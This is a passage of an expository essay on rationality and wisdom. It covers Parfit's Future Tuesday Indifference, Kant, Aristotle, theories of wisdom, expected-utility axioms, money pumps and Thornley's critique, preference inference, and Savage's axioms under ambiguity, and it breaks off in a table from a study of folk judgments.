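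*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays. His detachment comes over him every Tuesday whether or not he knows what day it is. Locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could infer that it was Tuesday because he no longer minded pain. So his preference may depend on how the pain feels and not on the day. To separate the two, the post offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. The Tuesday suffering would come from a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday, so that his detachment doesn't help. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

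This dilemma is a problem for Indy, but it doesn't prove that the attitude is irrational. For that, the post relies on intuition, and a determined follower of Hume can answer that the man who chooses the machine is bizarre and unlucky but not irrational. That answer is harder to accept once nobody can soften it by imagining that the pain doesn't hurt.

A desire-based theorist could try to condemn the man by counting the desires he will have on Tuesday as well as his present ones. But he doesn't care now about what he will want on Tuesday, so the theorist must explain why those future desires give him a reason now. If the explanation is that nobody should ignore a future desire merely because of the day it falls on, the theorist has conceded that a pattern of caring can be arbitrary and that arbitrariness is a fault, which is most of what Parfit wanted to show.

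### Kant's limits on goals

Immanuel Kant thought that reason alone limits what people may aim at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his distinction between two kinds of command. "If you intend to go to law school, take the LSAT" is hypothetical, and does not apply to anyone who has no use for the admission test. "If someone is drowning nearby, offer assistance" is categorical, and applies whatever the bystander wants. Kant's best-known test for such commands is to act only on a principle that one could also will everyone to follow. For example, a man who needs money plans to borrow it by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone made such promises when they needed money, nobody would believe them, and his plan would fail. Kant therefore thinks that the man cannot consistently will both his plan and a world in which everyone shares it, whatever he happens to want.

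The philosopher Philippa Foot objected that a moral command may be like a rule of etiquette, which applies to people regardless of their goals without giving them a reason to obey. A Kantian therefore has to show that morality differs from etiquette in this respect, and philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has done so.

Even if Kant is right, his test does more to limit how people treat one another than to rule out pointless goals. Talia could will that everyone count blades of grass, and Parfit's man could apparently will that everyone ignore future Tuesdays. But Kant also recognised duties to oneself, such as developing one's talents, which might count against both. The vain commander is easier to condemn, because he is sacrificing his soldiers' lives for a grudge and Kant forbade treating people merely as means.

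### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In Book VI, chapter 12 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to work out and do whatever will achieve a chosen goal. People praise cleverness when the goal is noble and call it mere cunning when the goal is base. He thought practical wisdom requires cleverness, but that a person must also be good to have it.

In the same chapter he remarks that virtue makes the target right, while practical wisdom makes the things that lead to it right. That can suggest that a wise person is just a clever person whose upbringing happened to give her good goals, and that wisdom involves no ability a clever villain lacks. In *Practical Wisdom, Extended Rationality, and Human Agency*, Hacker-Wright (2023) defends a view in Aristotle's tradition that practical wisdom is a power separate from cleverness, which people use to reason about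 the goals themselves.

Hacker-Wright borrows an example from the philosopher of action Sergio Tenenbaum, of someone who swims across shark-infested water to retrieve a floating five-dollar bill. If the swimmer values his life more than five dollars, his greed has made him instrumentally irrational. If he has a fetish for five-dollar bills, his choice of means may be perfectly good, but Hacker-Wright still calls him substantively irrational. Suppose two other people stay on the beach, one because he merely prefers safety to five dollars, and the other because he understands how little five dollars matters in a human life. If both woke up tomorrow with the fetish, the first would have nothing left to keep him out of the water, while the second could still recognise that the craving was absurd.

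People who misjudge the worth of a life give a skeptic better evidence that grasping it is a separate power, not just a firmer preference. A clever fool gets what he wants from day to day but never asks what kind of life he is leading. Another man has thought about how a person should live and has wrongly settled on reputation. Hacker-Wright says this second man is doing the same sort of reasoning as a wise one, but getting it wrong. If wisdom were only cleverness plus good goals, the two men would have failed in exactly the same way, and they don't seem to have.

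Some philosophers resist this picture because they think it would require a complete life plan that assigns a weight to every goal, which only a philosopher could draw up. Hacker-Wright agrees that wise people have no such plan. He counts rigidity about a good goal as a vice, and suggests that this may explain why, in a well-known experiment, seminary students on their way to give a talk walked past a stranger who needed help.

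### Socrates, Nozick and Ryan

Philosophers who agree that wisdom is more than cleverness disagree about what else it includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) begins with Plato's story that the oracle at Delphi declared nobody wiser than Socrates. Socrates then questioned politicians, poets and craftsmen, and found that they all claimed to know more than they did. One theory taken from this story is that people are wise to the extent that they believe they aren't. But many foolish people correctly believe that they aren't wise. Humility is probably part of wisdom, since a person who can't admit ignorance won't learn much, but it can't be all of it.

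Robert Nozick identified wisdom with knowing what one needs to know to live well. His long list of such knowledge includes which goals matter most, how to reach them without sacrificing too much, when one has achieved a goal sufficiently, what one's real motives are, and which limits one has to accept. This is much closer to what people hope for when they seek advice. However, a person could know everything on the list and still live very recklessly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom*, an older entry, denies that such a person is wise, and counts Nozick among the philosophers who would add that the wise also live by what they know.

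Dennis Whitcomb rejects that addition. He imagines a man who knows how to live well but is so depressed that he wants only to stay in his room. Whitcomb would take this man's advice to heart and think him wise. The example is strong because depression is an illness. The reckless man has no such excuse, so the example doesn't help his case.

Sharon Ryan proposed that wisdom is a deep kind of rationality. On her account, a wise person has justified beliefs about many academic subjects and about how to live, is committed to living rationally, has very few unjustified beliefs, and is sensitive to their own limitations. Ryan requires justified beliefs rather than knowledge because knowledge has to be true, and Socrates and Confucius should still count as wise despite mistakes that nobody in their time could have avoided.

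Fileva and Tresan (2012), in *Wisdom Beyond Rationality*, accept this about physics and geography but not about morality. They imagine that Smith reads a seemingly decisive argument for killing unwilling innocents, including his own children, whenever their organs would save more lives. The argument contains a fallacy too subtle for him to notice, and everyone he has good reason to trust on moral questions accepts the conclusion. His belief is justified, so Ryan's theory allows him to be wise even though he is ready to hand over his children. Ryan could answer that horror at the conclusion is evidence against the argument, and that Smith therefore wasn't justified. This answer is plausible for such an extreme conclusion, but less plausible for a milder moral error that everyone around him shares. In that case Smith is rational but mistaken, like the commander who attacked in good faith on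 false intelligence. Because Smith's mistake is about what matters, it is natural to deny that he is wise.

### How people reason about goals

If wisdom involves reasoning about goals, that reasoning often makes a vague goal specific. In an example of Hubin's, a man desperately wants the respect of his estranged brother. A psychosurgeon offers to forcibly anaesthetise the brother and alter his brain so that he feels respect. The man refuses, and in refusing he finds out that he wanted respect he had earned. He learned this by considering a case that fitted the words of his goal and finding that he did not want it, without learning any new fact about his brother.

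People also test their goals against one another. Fileva and Tresan describe a colonel ordered to send his troops up a hill. He believes that obeying would be immoral and that disobeying would bring him disgrace and his family ostracism. Listing his justified beliefs about morality and prudence can't settle the matter, because they support opposite choices. He has to judge which goal should give way in this case and be able to bear the loss. Conflicts can also build up slowly. In an example from Hacker-Wright, a man with a paper to finish keeps choosing to work on a musical composition instead. None of these choices need be irrational by itself, but by the deadline he hasn't written the paper, and over the whole period he has failed at something he cared about.

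Some goals look different once a person knows what achieving them is like. Fehige allows for this within a theory based on desires. On his view, something is dear to a person if she would be pleased when she pictured it fully and vividly while calm, sober and undisturbed. To try this, the vain commander would have to picture the useless hill, the dead and his rival's probable indifference, and he might get no pleasure from it.

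Hacker-Wright works through a case from Augustine's *Confessions* in which all of this happens to one man. At thirty-one, Augustine was a rhetorician in Milan, preparing a speech in praise of the emperor that he knew would be full of lies. Acutely anxious, he saw a drunken beggar making merry in the street and thought the beggar was the happier man. The beggar had also come by his wine honestly, by wishing people good day, while Augustine was chasing a "swollen reputation" by lying.

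Until then Augustine might have said only that he wanted to succeed. The encounter made him describe his goal more exactly, as a reputation that he could win only by flattery. He could then compare that goal with something else he cared about, being good. In Hacker-Wright's short version of the conflict, a good human being does not lie, the life of a rhetorician requires lying, and so that life is not fit for Augustine. He could hardly have felt the force of the second premise before he took up the career. His years as a rhetorician had also taught him how anxious that life was. He began a longer chain of thought rather than concluding that he should take up begging, and in the end he gave up rhetoric and devoted himself to God.

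A follower of Hume can accept every step of this. Augustine already wanted to be good and to be at peace, and he discovered that rhetoric was a poor means to both. The Humean and Hacker-Wright would disagree only about an imaginary Augustine who enjoyed the flattery, slept well and had never minded lying. The Humean could not criticize this man's goal, whereas Hacker-Wright would say that the man has a false view of how a human being should live. So both sides can use the three ways of reasoning about goals, which probably cover most of the cases in which real people reconsider what they want.

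### Revising beliefs wisely

Wisdom also requires beliefs that do more than fit together. Tim's beliefs about being Superman fit together, but they don't make him wise. A wise person must at least be epistemically rational, and even that isn't enough. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes someone who knows only a few trivial things and never claims to know more than she does. Her beliefs can't be faulted, but she knows too little for anyone to ask her advice.

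A person may be unwise because she has never looked into anything that matters. Similarly, a commander who sends out no scouts may believe only what his meagre evidence supports, but he is at fault for not seeking better evidence before risking a battalion. A wise person investigates the questions on which her important decisions depend, and she looks hardest where a mistake would do the most harm.

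A wise person also knows the limits of her competence. The craftsmen Socrates questioned understood their crafts but wrongly assumed that this qualified them to speak about everything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers consider open-mindedness essential to wisdom, and Shane Ryan requires that a wise person suspend belief when appropriate. Knowing one's real motives, which Nozick includes in wisdom, is also relevant here. A commander who recognises how badly he wants the hill has a reason to reread the discouraging reports.

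### Whether "wise" is only praise

Yudkowsky's complaint that people use "rational" to mean little more than "I agree" may apply even more strongly to "wise". Fileva and Tresan observe that people can be too patient or too kind, and can use their wit to ridicule others, but that nobody, it seems, can be too wise or put wisdom to bad use. They conclude that good use is part of the concept of wisdom. A cynic could explain it more simply by saying that speakers stop calling people wise once they dislike their goals.

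The best reply is that speakers don't use "wise" to mean only "has goals I share". Parents who want their son to study medicine may still think him unwise if he chose it without thinking about what doctors do. An atheist can think that Augustine was wise about ambition without sharing the goal he gave it up for. And Whitcomb argues that even a deeply evil person could be wise. Most philosophers of wisdom disagree with him, but they understand his claim and argue against it. If "wise" meant only "has goals I share", his claim would be close to a contradiction and there would be nothing to argue about.

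The word gets its content from abilities that people with different goals can recognise in one another, such as noticing when two goals conflict, foreseeing what a life will be like, and admitting to oneself why one wants something. This reply doesn't entirely remove the speaker's values. Two people who agree about every step of Augustine's reasoning may still disagree about whether the goal he ended up with was good, and therefore, on Aristotle's view, about whether he was wise. But that disagreement is about what is good, and it is a reason not to use the word only if nobody can be right or wrong about that.

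### Whether the vain commander is irrational

Few people would call a commander wise if he sacrificed a battalion for a hill just to outdo a rival. Hume would not call him irrational, even if the commander admitted that the hill was the lesser good and preferred it anyway. Nor would Broome and the other strict theorists, unless the commander believes he ought not to attack and intends to attack anyway.

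An instrumentalist has to ask what else the commander wants. If he cares more about his men or his career than about the rivalry, the attack defeats his purposes and he is instrumentally irrational. If he still cares most about the rivalry after calmly picturing the result, the instrumentalist can call him vain and dangerous but not irrational.

Philosophers who accept both value-based reasons and substantive rationality will call the commander irrational, because he knows that the hill is useless and that soldiers will die for it. They need not say the same of Smith, whose evidence misled him about what was right. On their view, a bad goal is irrational only when the agent had enough information to see that it was bad. Kantians will condemn the commander for what he is prepared to do to his soldiers, though they may find Talia merely odd.

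Hacker-Wright comes closest to treating every lack of wisdom as a lack of rationality, since for him the unwise person either fails to reason about goals or reasons about them badly. Ryan's definition of wisdom as deep rationality seems to have the same consequence, but people who never had the chance to study history or science fall short of her standard through no failure of reason. On most other accounts, inexperience can also leave a person unwise without making them irrational. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom took a long time to acquire. A new lieutenant with decent goals, consistent plans and beliefs that fit his evidence has done nothing irrational, but he isn't wise yet if he doesn't know what a winter in the trenches does to the men under him.

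## Mathematical results on consistent choice

The commander's calculation assigned utilities of +10 to victory, −15 to defeat and 0 to staying put. Nobody can observe these utilities directly, but in the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an observer can work them out from the commander's preferences if those preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms. The usual modern version of their theorem has four axioms.

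The axioms apply to prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 0.7 chance of victory and a 0.3 chance of defeat. Write A ≻ B for "the agent prefers A to B", A ≽ B for "the agent prefers A to B or is indifferent between them", and *p*A + (1 − *p*)C for a prospect that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the axioms in this form:

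| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent ranks every pair of prospects, as better, worse or equally good. | For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is better than B and another is worse. | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ B ≻ *q*A + (1 − *q*)C for some *p* and *q* strictly between 0 and 1. |
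| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third prospect to both sides leaves a preference unchanged. | If A ≻ B, then *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C for every C and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1. |

Continuity requires the commander to attack if his chance of victory is high enough and to stay if it is low enough. Now suppose he would rather take the hill than a nearby bridge, and then learns there is a one-in-five chance that headquarters will cancel whichever operation he picks. Independence requires him to still prefer the hill, because a cancellation would leave him in the same position either way.

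If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that A ≽ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. The converse also holds, so if an agent's preferences violate any of the axioms, no utility function can represent them in this way.

If defeat has a utility of 0 and victory a utility of 1, the utility of staying is the chance of victory at which the commander says he would be indifferent between attacking and staying. If he answers 0.6, staying has a utility of 0.6. This is the old scale in different units: adding 15 to each of −15, 0 and +10 and dividing by 25 gives 0, 0.6 and 1. Changing the zero point or the unit never changes which option ranks higher.

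On this approach, staying has a utility of 0.6 because of what he prefers, so that utility can't explain why he prefers staying to a poor gamble. The vain commander can satisfy the axioms as easily as a sensible one. Researchers often test whether people, and now language models, satisfy these axioms, but the theorem gives nobody a reason to obey them. Anyone who thinks that rational agents must maximise expected utility has to defend each axiom separately.

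### Charging for a preference cycle

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose she has an apple and 10 coins, and would pay 1 coin to swap any fruit for one she prefers.

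| Trade | Fruit she then holds | Coins left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | 10 |
| Pays 1 to swap the apple for a quince | Quince | 9 |
| Pays 1 to swap the quince for a pear | Pear | 8 |
| Pays 1 to swap the pear for an apple | Apple | 7 |

She has her apple back and is 3 coins poorer. After three rounds she has the apple and 1 coin.

This simple pump works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. Suppose she knows that exactly these three offers are coming and that the dealing ends as soon as she refuses one. She can foresee that if she buys the pear, she will then buy the apple and end up with the apple and 7 coins. She prefers the quince and 9 coins, so she buys the quince and stops, having paid 1 coin for a fruit she likes better than the one she started with. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps that also work on people with full foresight.

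*Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) argues that the buyer in a money pump misunderstands her situation. She pays for the quince as if no more trades were coming, which would be a mistake whatever her preferences were. The paper adds that real people would notice something was wrong long before they were ruined. This is a good explanation of why we don't see people bankrupted by cyclic preferences, but the cycle causes difficulty even without a trader. If someone puts all three fruits on a table and tells her to take one, she will prefer another fruit to whichever she picks.

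### Thornley on the missing theorem

Some writers on artificial intelligence say mathematicians have proved that any agent who does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems these writers cite and argued that none of them proves their claim.

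Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses. Other theorems do, but they concern degrees of belief. The person in the earlier example gave a claim a credence of 0.61 and its denial 0.40. She should therefore regard 61p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true, and 40p as a fair price for one that pays £1 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends £1.01 and is certain to receive £1. This is a "Dutch book". It shows that incoherent credences can lead to a certain loss, but it does not constrain her preferences among outcomes. Another result, the complete class theorem, connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

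Thornley thinks the claim breaks down at completeness. Suppose a student has places at a medical school (A) and a conservatoire (B), and prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, an extra £1,000 a year from the medical school (A+) would make her prefer medical school, but it doesn't. She prefers A+ to A but can't rank B against either.

Someone can try to money-pump her by offering her B in exchange for A+, which she holds. She doesn't think B is worse than A+, so she may accept. He then offers her A in exchange for B, and she may accept again because she doesn't think A is worse than B. She now has the medical place without the £1,000, which she could have kept by making no trades.

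But her preferences did not make her accept at either step. To avoid this outcome, Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A+, this rule forbids her to take A, so she keeps B. The rule never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what she will be offered, and she can reason backwards from the last offer. Suppose the rule forbids X because it is worse than A+, and the only alternative, Y, is worse than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A+. She would have foreseen that both options were worse than A+, so she would never have given it up.

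A drawback of the rule is that what someone may choose depends on what she has already turned down. Suppose two students both hold B and have identical preferences, but only the first was ever offered A+, which she turned down. She may not now take A, while the second student may. People who think a sensible chooser should consider only what lies ahead will find this strange, but it hardly proves that the first student is irrational, since she can say that she is carrying out a plan.

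*Let's look for coherence theorems*, an online post that follows up Thornley's argument, drew other objections from its readers. One pointed out that a clever opponent might exploit the rule. For example, a woman turns down her first suitor, finds every later one worse, refuses them all because of the rule, and stays single. The same reader conceded that this outcome is not dominated if she can't rank being single against being married. She also lacked the foresight that Thornley's guarantee requires, since she would have married the first suitor if she had known who was coming. But few people know what they will be offered, so the guarantee covers less of real life than it may seem to. The post's writer added that the rule suits games in which the player always holds something she can keep, and that most games are not like that.

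### Refusing every risk

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to predict how an agent will behave. He still rejects the general claim, because no one has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but won't accept even the smallest risk of C to get A. She will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and also to remove a risk of 1% or 0.01%. That may be foolish, but she gets a lower risk of C for her penny, so she hasn't suffered a guaranteed loss.

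A game in *Let's look for coherence theorems* turns on a similar refusal. A player may decline to play, or she may name a whole number. If she names the hidden number she loses, and if she names any other number she wins. Declining isn't dominated, because any number she might name could be the hidden one. Now let *g* be the utility she would gain by winning, compared with declining, and *l* the utility she would lose by losing. Naming the number *n* has a higher expected utility than declining whenever

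P(*n*) < *g* / (*g* + *l*).

If losing is 999 times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 0.001. There are infinitely many whole numbers and their probabilities add up to no more than 1, so some of these probabilities must fall below the limit, whatever *g* and *l* are. A utility maximiser would therefore always play. A player who always declines does not maximise expected utility under any probabilities and utilities, yet her strategy is not dominated.

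One reader objected that she is passing up free money. That criticism is fair, but it differs from the charge that she is certain to lose. The post leaves open whether a similar counterexample exists for games with a fixed maximum number of turns.

### Whether being exploitable matters

Even a real money pump harms an agent only if somebody operates it. Bales asks whether very capable AI systems would be free of exploitable preferences, and much of his answer applies to any agent. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can give a board cyclic preferences even when every member's preferences are transitive. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies keep voting this way despite fierce competition, presumably because the danger is small or voting has other advantages.

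To exploit such a cycle, an outsider has to know about it, want to use it, and control the goods. Someone in that position can usually take advantage of the agent more simply, by lying, making threats or knowing more about the market, and perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. Consistency also takes effort that an agent could spend on learning about the market. Calculating exact expected utilities over a very detailed description of the world would take impractically long.

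According to AI Impacts, the threat of loss can make an agent more consistent only if the agent can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to matter, the agent wants to avoid the loss, and it can change its own preferences. Bales concludes that exploitation probably pushes capable agents somewhat closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet, but is unlikely to push them all the way. If an agent would lose more by removing an inconsistency than by keeping it, keeping it looks like bounded rationality, which means choosing well with limited time, information and computing power.

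### Maurice stays at home

Any cycle can also be removed by redescribing what the agent wants. Bales describes someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. She could say that she wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, and those preferences contain no cycle. In general, an observer can assign a utility of 1 to whatever an agent actually does and 0 to everything else. If that is allowed, every agent maximises utility, and consistency rules out no behaviour.

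The difficulty is that some redescriptions are perfectly sensible. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice can explain this. Cities bore him, and mountains frighten him, so he would rather see Rome than climb. But he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing, whereas going to Rome instead would merely be cultured. What looked like one option, home, is really two for him:

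home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice.

The cycle is gone, and few people would call Maurice irrational. Filipović then introduces Herb, a share investor whose only objective is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. He can split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", and his cycle disappears too.

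Broome concludes that something other than consistency must separate good redescriptions from bad ones. One could count two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one, or let Herb split Fiat into two outcomes but require him to be indifferent between them. Either way, some preferences are unreasonable in themselves. Broome uses this against followers of Hume who accept any preferences as long as they are consistent. He thinks they must concede either that consistency rules out nothing or that some preferences are unreasonable even when they are consistent.

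Broome's own standard isn't easy to apply. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would feel silly, not cowardly, if he stayed at home, because he would spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains. To decide whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to count staying at home as two options, Broome seems to need a list of acceptable feelings, and it is unclear where he would get one.

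Humeans have two main replies. James Dreier appeals to choices Maurice could never actually face. Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, so he violates transitivity unless he also prefers home without cowardice to mountaineering. Mamou replies that decision theory begins only after someone has described the options in a way that includes everything the agent cares about, so Maurice can't switch descriptions whenever it suits him. Filipović objects that Herb could pass both tests, since he may well have the right preferences about imaginary choices and seems to care which shares are offered together. Filipović suggests it might be better to stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required in some kinds of decision but not in others.

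A Humean can give a better account of Herb than Filipović allows. If a high return is Herb's only objective, the two versions of Fiat don't differ in anything he wants, so his cycle remains and acting on it defeats his own purpose. If he also cares, for its own sake, about not buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen, he has a second objective, and a Humean can call him peculiar without calling him irrational. Consistency is therefore an empty test only for someone who has to infer the agent's objectives from the same choices the test is supposed to judge.

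### What choices reveal about goals

That second position is common. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine whether a computer could learn what people want by watching what they do. They generously assume that the computer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Suppose a woman always chooses salad when she orders lunch in advance, and always takes cake when a trolley comes past her desk. At least four accounts fit:

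| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Salad when ordering ahead, cake from the trolley | She always picks what she wants most |
| Cake when ordering ahead, salad from the trolley | She always picks what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She follows fixed habits |
| Salad on both occasions | She gives in to temptation when she can see the cake |

All four explanations predict the same lunches, so watching her for another year won't show which is true. But someone who wants to help her needs to know. If she wants cake from the trolley, they should leave the trolley where it is, but if she is giving in to temptation, they should perhaps send it to another floor.

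Armstrong and Mindermann put this in general terms. They call what a person wants her reward function, R, and the way she turns wants into actions her planner, *p*, so her behaviour is π = *p*(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner yields π regardless of R. Each planner also has a reverse, −*p*, which treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −*p*(R) = *p*(−R). It follows that −*p*(−R) = *p*(R) = π, which means that somebody who pursues her goals well behaves exactly like somebody with the opposite goals who pursues them as badly as possible.

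Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account doesn't help. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. The first three accounts of the lunches need little more than a list of what she does. Reversing an account makes it barely longer, so simplicity can't distinguish what she wants from its opposite. The account that most people would believe takes more information, because it has to specify how strong the temptation is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about the first three accounts and about reversal for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that the believable account is longer is only a conjecture, but it is plausible because real biases are intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed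 what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A common one is that people choose better options more often and make their mistakes at random. This rules out the possibility that the woman always picks what she wants least, but it also implies that she wants the cake, because she takes it every time and random mistakes wouldn't be so regular. The observer can instead assume a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasure, and estimate both its strength and what she wants. If the observer also assumes that she wants the same lunch on both occasions, the temptation account fits well.

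Asking her would help only if the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say about their regrets. "I wish I hadn't eaten that" is one more piece of behaviour, and somebody who always did the opposite of what she wanted might say it when she was delighted. Dennett makes the same sort of assumption when he presumes that people are rational and revises downward. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, and infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. We can still make such judgements, but anyone who calls an agent irrational because of what it did is relying on some view of what it wanted, and should be prepared to defend that view.

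### Probabilities without evidence

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the agent's probabilities as given, but in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms behaves as if she had both a utility function and a precise probability for every event. Many economists define rationality under uncertainty as satisfying these axioms. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue that satisfying them is neither enough to make someone rational nor always necessary.

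To show that consistency isn't enough for rationality, Gilboa and colleagues describe a graduate student who may satisfy all of Savage's axioms but is still deluded. He is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to understand him. He gave zero probability to being less than brilliant, so no evidence can raise that probability.

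Their argument that the axioms aren't always necessary starts with two coins. You have tossed one 1,000 times and got 500 heads, and a stranger hands you the other. If you must give each a precise probability of heads, you will probably say 0.5 for both, although you have a great deal of evidence about the first coin and none about the second. A defender of Savage can answer that ten heads in a row should hardly change your estimate for your own coin but might change your estimate for the stranger's a lot. That is true, but how much you should change your estimate for the stranger's coin depends on how likely you thought it was to be biased, and you had no evidence about that either.

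*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) imagines a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and asks for the probability that all cydophines are abordites. You don't know whether these are enzymes or grammatical structures. You might say 50%, as you would for a coin, but a coin has two similar sides to justify that answer. Here, cydophines might be a kind of abordite, abordites might be a kind of cydophine, the two might never overlap, or they might be unrelated categories. If you treat those four possibilities as equally likely, your answer becomes 25%. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler think it more rational to say "I don't know".

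Their other cases have higher stakes. In one, a government must decide whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons, and its experts disagree about how likely that is. If a probability of 90% would justify war and 20% would not, the government can hardly pick 90% just to have a number and go to war on that basis.

The psychology of such cases resembles that of an example by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they put the probability of blue below 1/3. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests that they put it above 1/3. No single probability fits both choices. The two choices also violate Savage's "sure-thing principle", which says that a result two bets share should not affect the choice between them.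 The bets on red and blue both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. If both paid on yellow, they would become the bets on "not blue" and "not red", so anyone who preferred red to blue should also prefer "not blue" to "not red". Many people keep their original choices after hearing this explained. This matters to Gilboa and his colleagues because they call a choice irrational when reasoning would lead the chooser to change it.

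Gilboa and colleagues describe two ways to choose without inventing a probability. One is to give up completeness, rank options only where the evidence allows, and otherwise stick with a default such as peace. They think completeness is easier to give up than it looks, because it requires a ranking of every pair of options but doesn't help anyone find one. Transitivity does help, since it combines a reason to prefer *f* to *g* and a reason to prefer *g* to *h* into a reason to prefer *f* to *h*.

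The other way is to consider every probability consistent with the evidence and choose the option whose worst expected result is best. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on blue might have no chance of winning. A bet on "not red" wins with probability 2/3, while a bet on "not blue" might win with probability only 1/3. Red and "not red" are therefore the better bets under this rule, and they are the ones most people choose.

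Gilboa and colleagues admit that neither way is perfect. Defaults favour whatever is already in place, and the worst-case rule breaks the sure-thing principle, a principle they find very attractive. They conclude that some decisions have no perfectly rational answer, and that people must sometimes trade consistency against well-grounded beliefs. This conflict is less severe for anyone who doesn't think coherence requires completeness. The student who can't rank medicine against music has not contradicted herself, and neither has a government that admits it doesn't know the odds.

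The commander whose scouts put his chance of victory between 0.5 and 0.8 has the same problem. If he settles on 0.65, attacking has an expected utility of +1.25, so he attacks. If he settles on 0.55, it is −1.25, so he stays. The scouts gave him no reason to pick either number. Under the worst-case rule he stays, because the expected utility of attacking could be as low as −2.5. He also stays if holding his position is the default. A commander who always follows either policy will pass up some attacks that would probably have succeeded. But he can explain to his officers why he stayed, whereas if he attacked based on 0.65, he couldn't explain where that number came from.

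## Experiments on how people judge and correct choices

A commander who explains to his officers why he stayed in camp will satisfy them only if they share his idea of a good reason. Psychologists and economists have studied what people expect of a rational person, how they judge others' decisions, and whether they stand by their own after hearing an argument against them.

### Rational people and reasonable people

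Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, compared how non-specialists use the words "rational" and "reasonable". They asked 239 online workers for three words to describe people who behave rationally and three for people who behave reasonably. The answers overlapped a good deal. Each word was among the most common descriptions of the other kind of person, and participants described both kinds as calm, thoughtful and intelligent. But they more often called rational people logical, analytical or unemotional, and reasonable people honest, kind or fair. In another study, 241 people expected a rational person to search through every alternative for the best one, and a reasonable person to be more willing to accept one that was good enough.

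Grossmann and colleagues also studied how people use the words unprompted, by collecting the nouns that most often follow each one in large bodies of text. Coders who didn't know the hypothesis marked which nouns concerned abstract or individual matters, such as "self", and which concerned circumstances or other people, such as "precaution". A noun could count as both.

| Source of text | Abstract or individual, after "rational" | Abstract or individual, after "reasonable" | Circumstances or others, after "rational" | Circumstances or others, after "reasonable" |
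|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online news | 33% | 6% | 4% | 40% |
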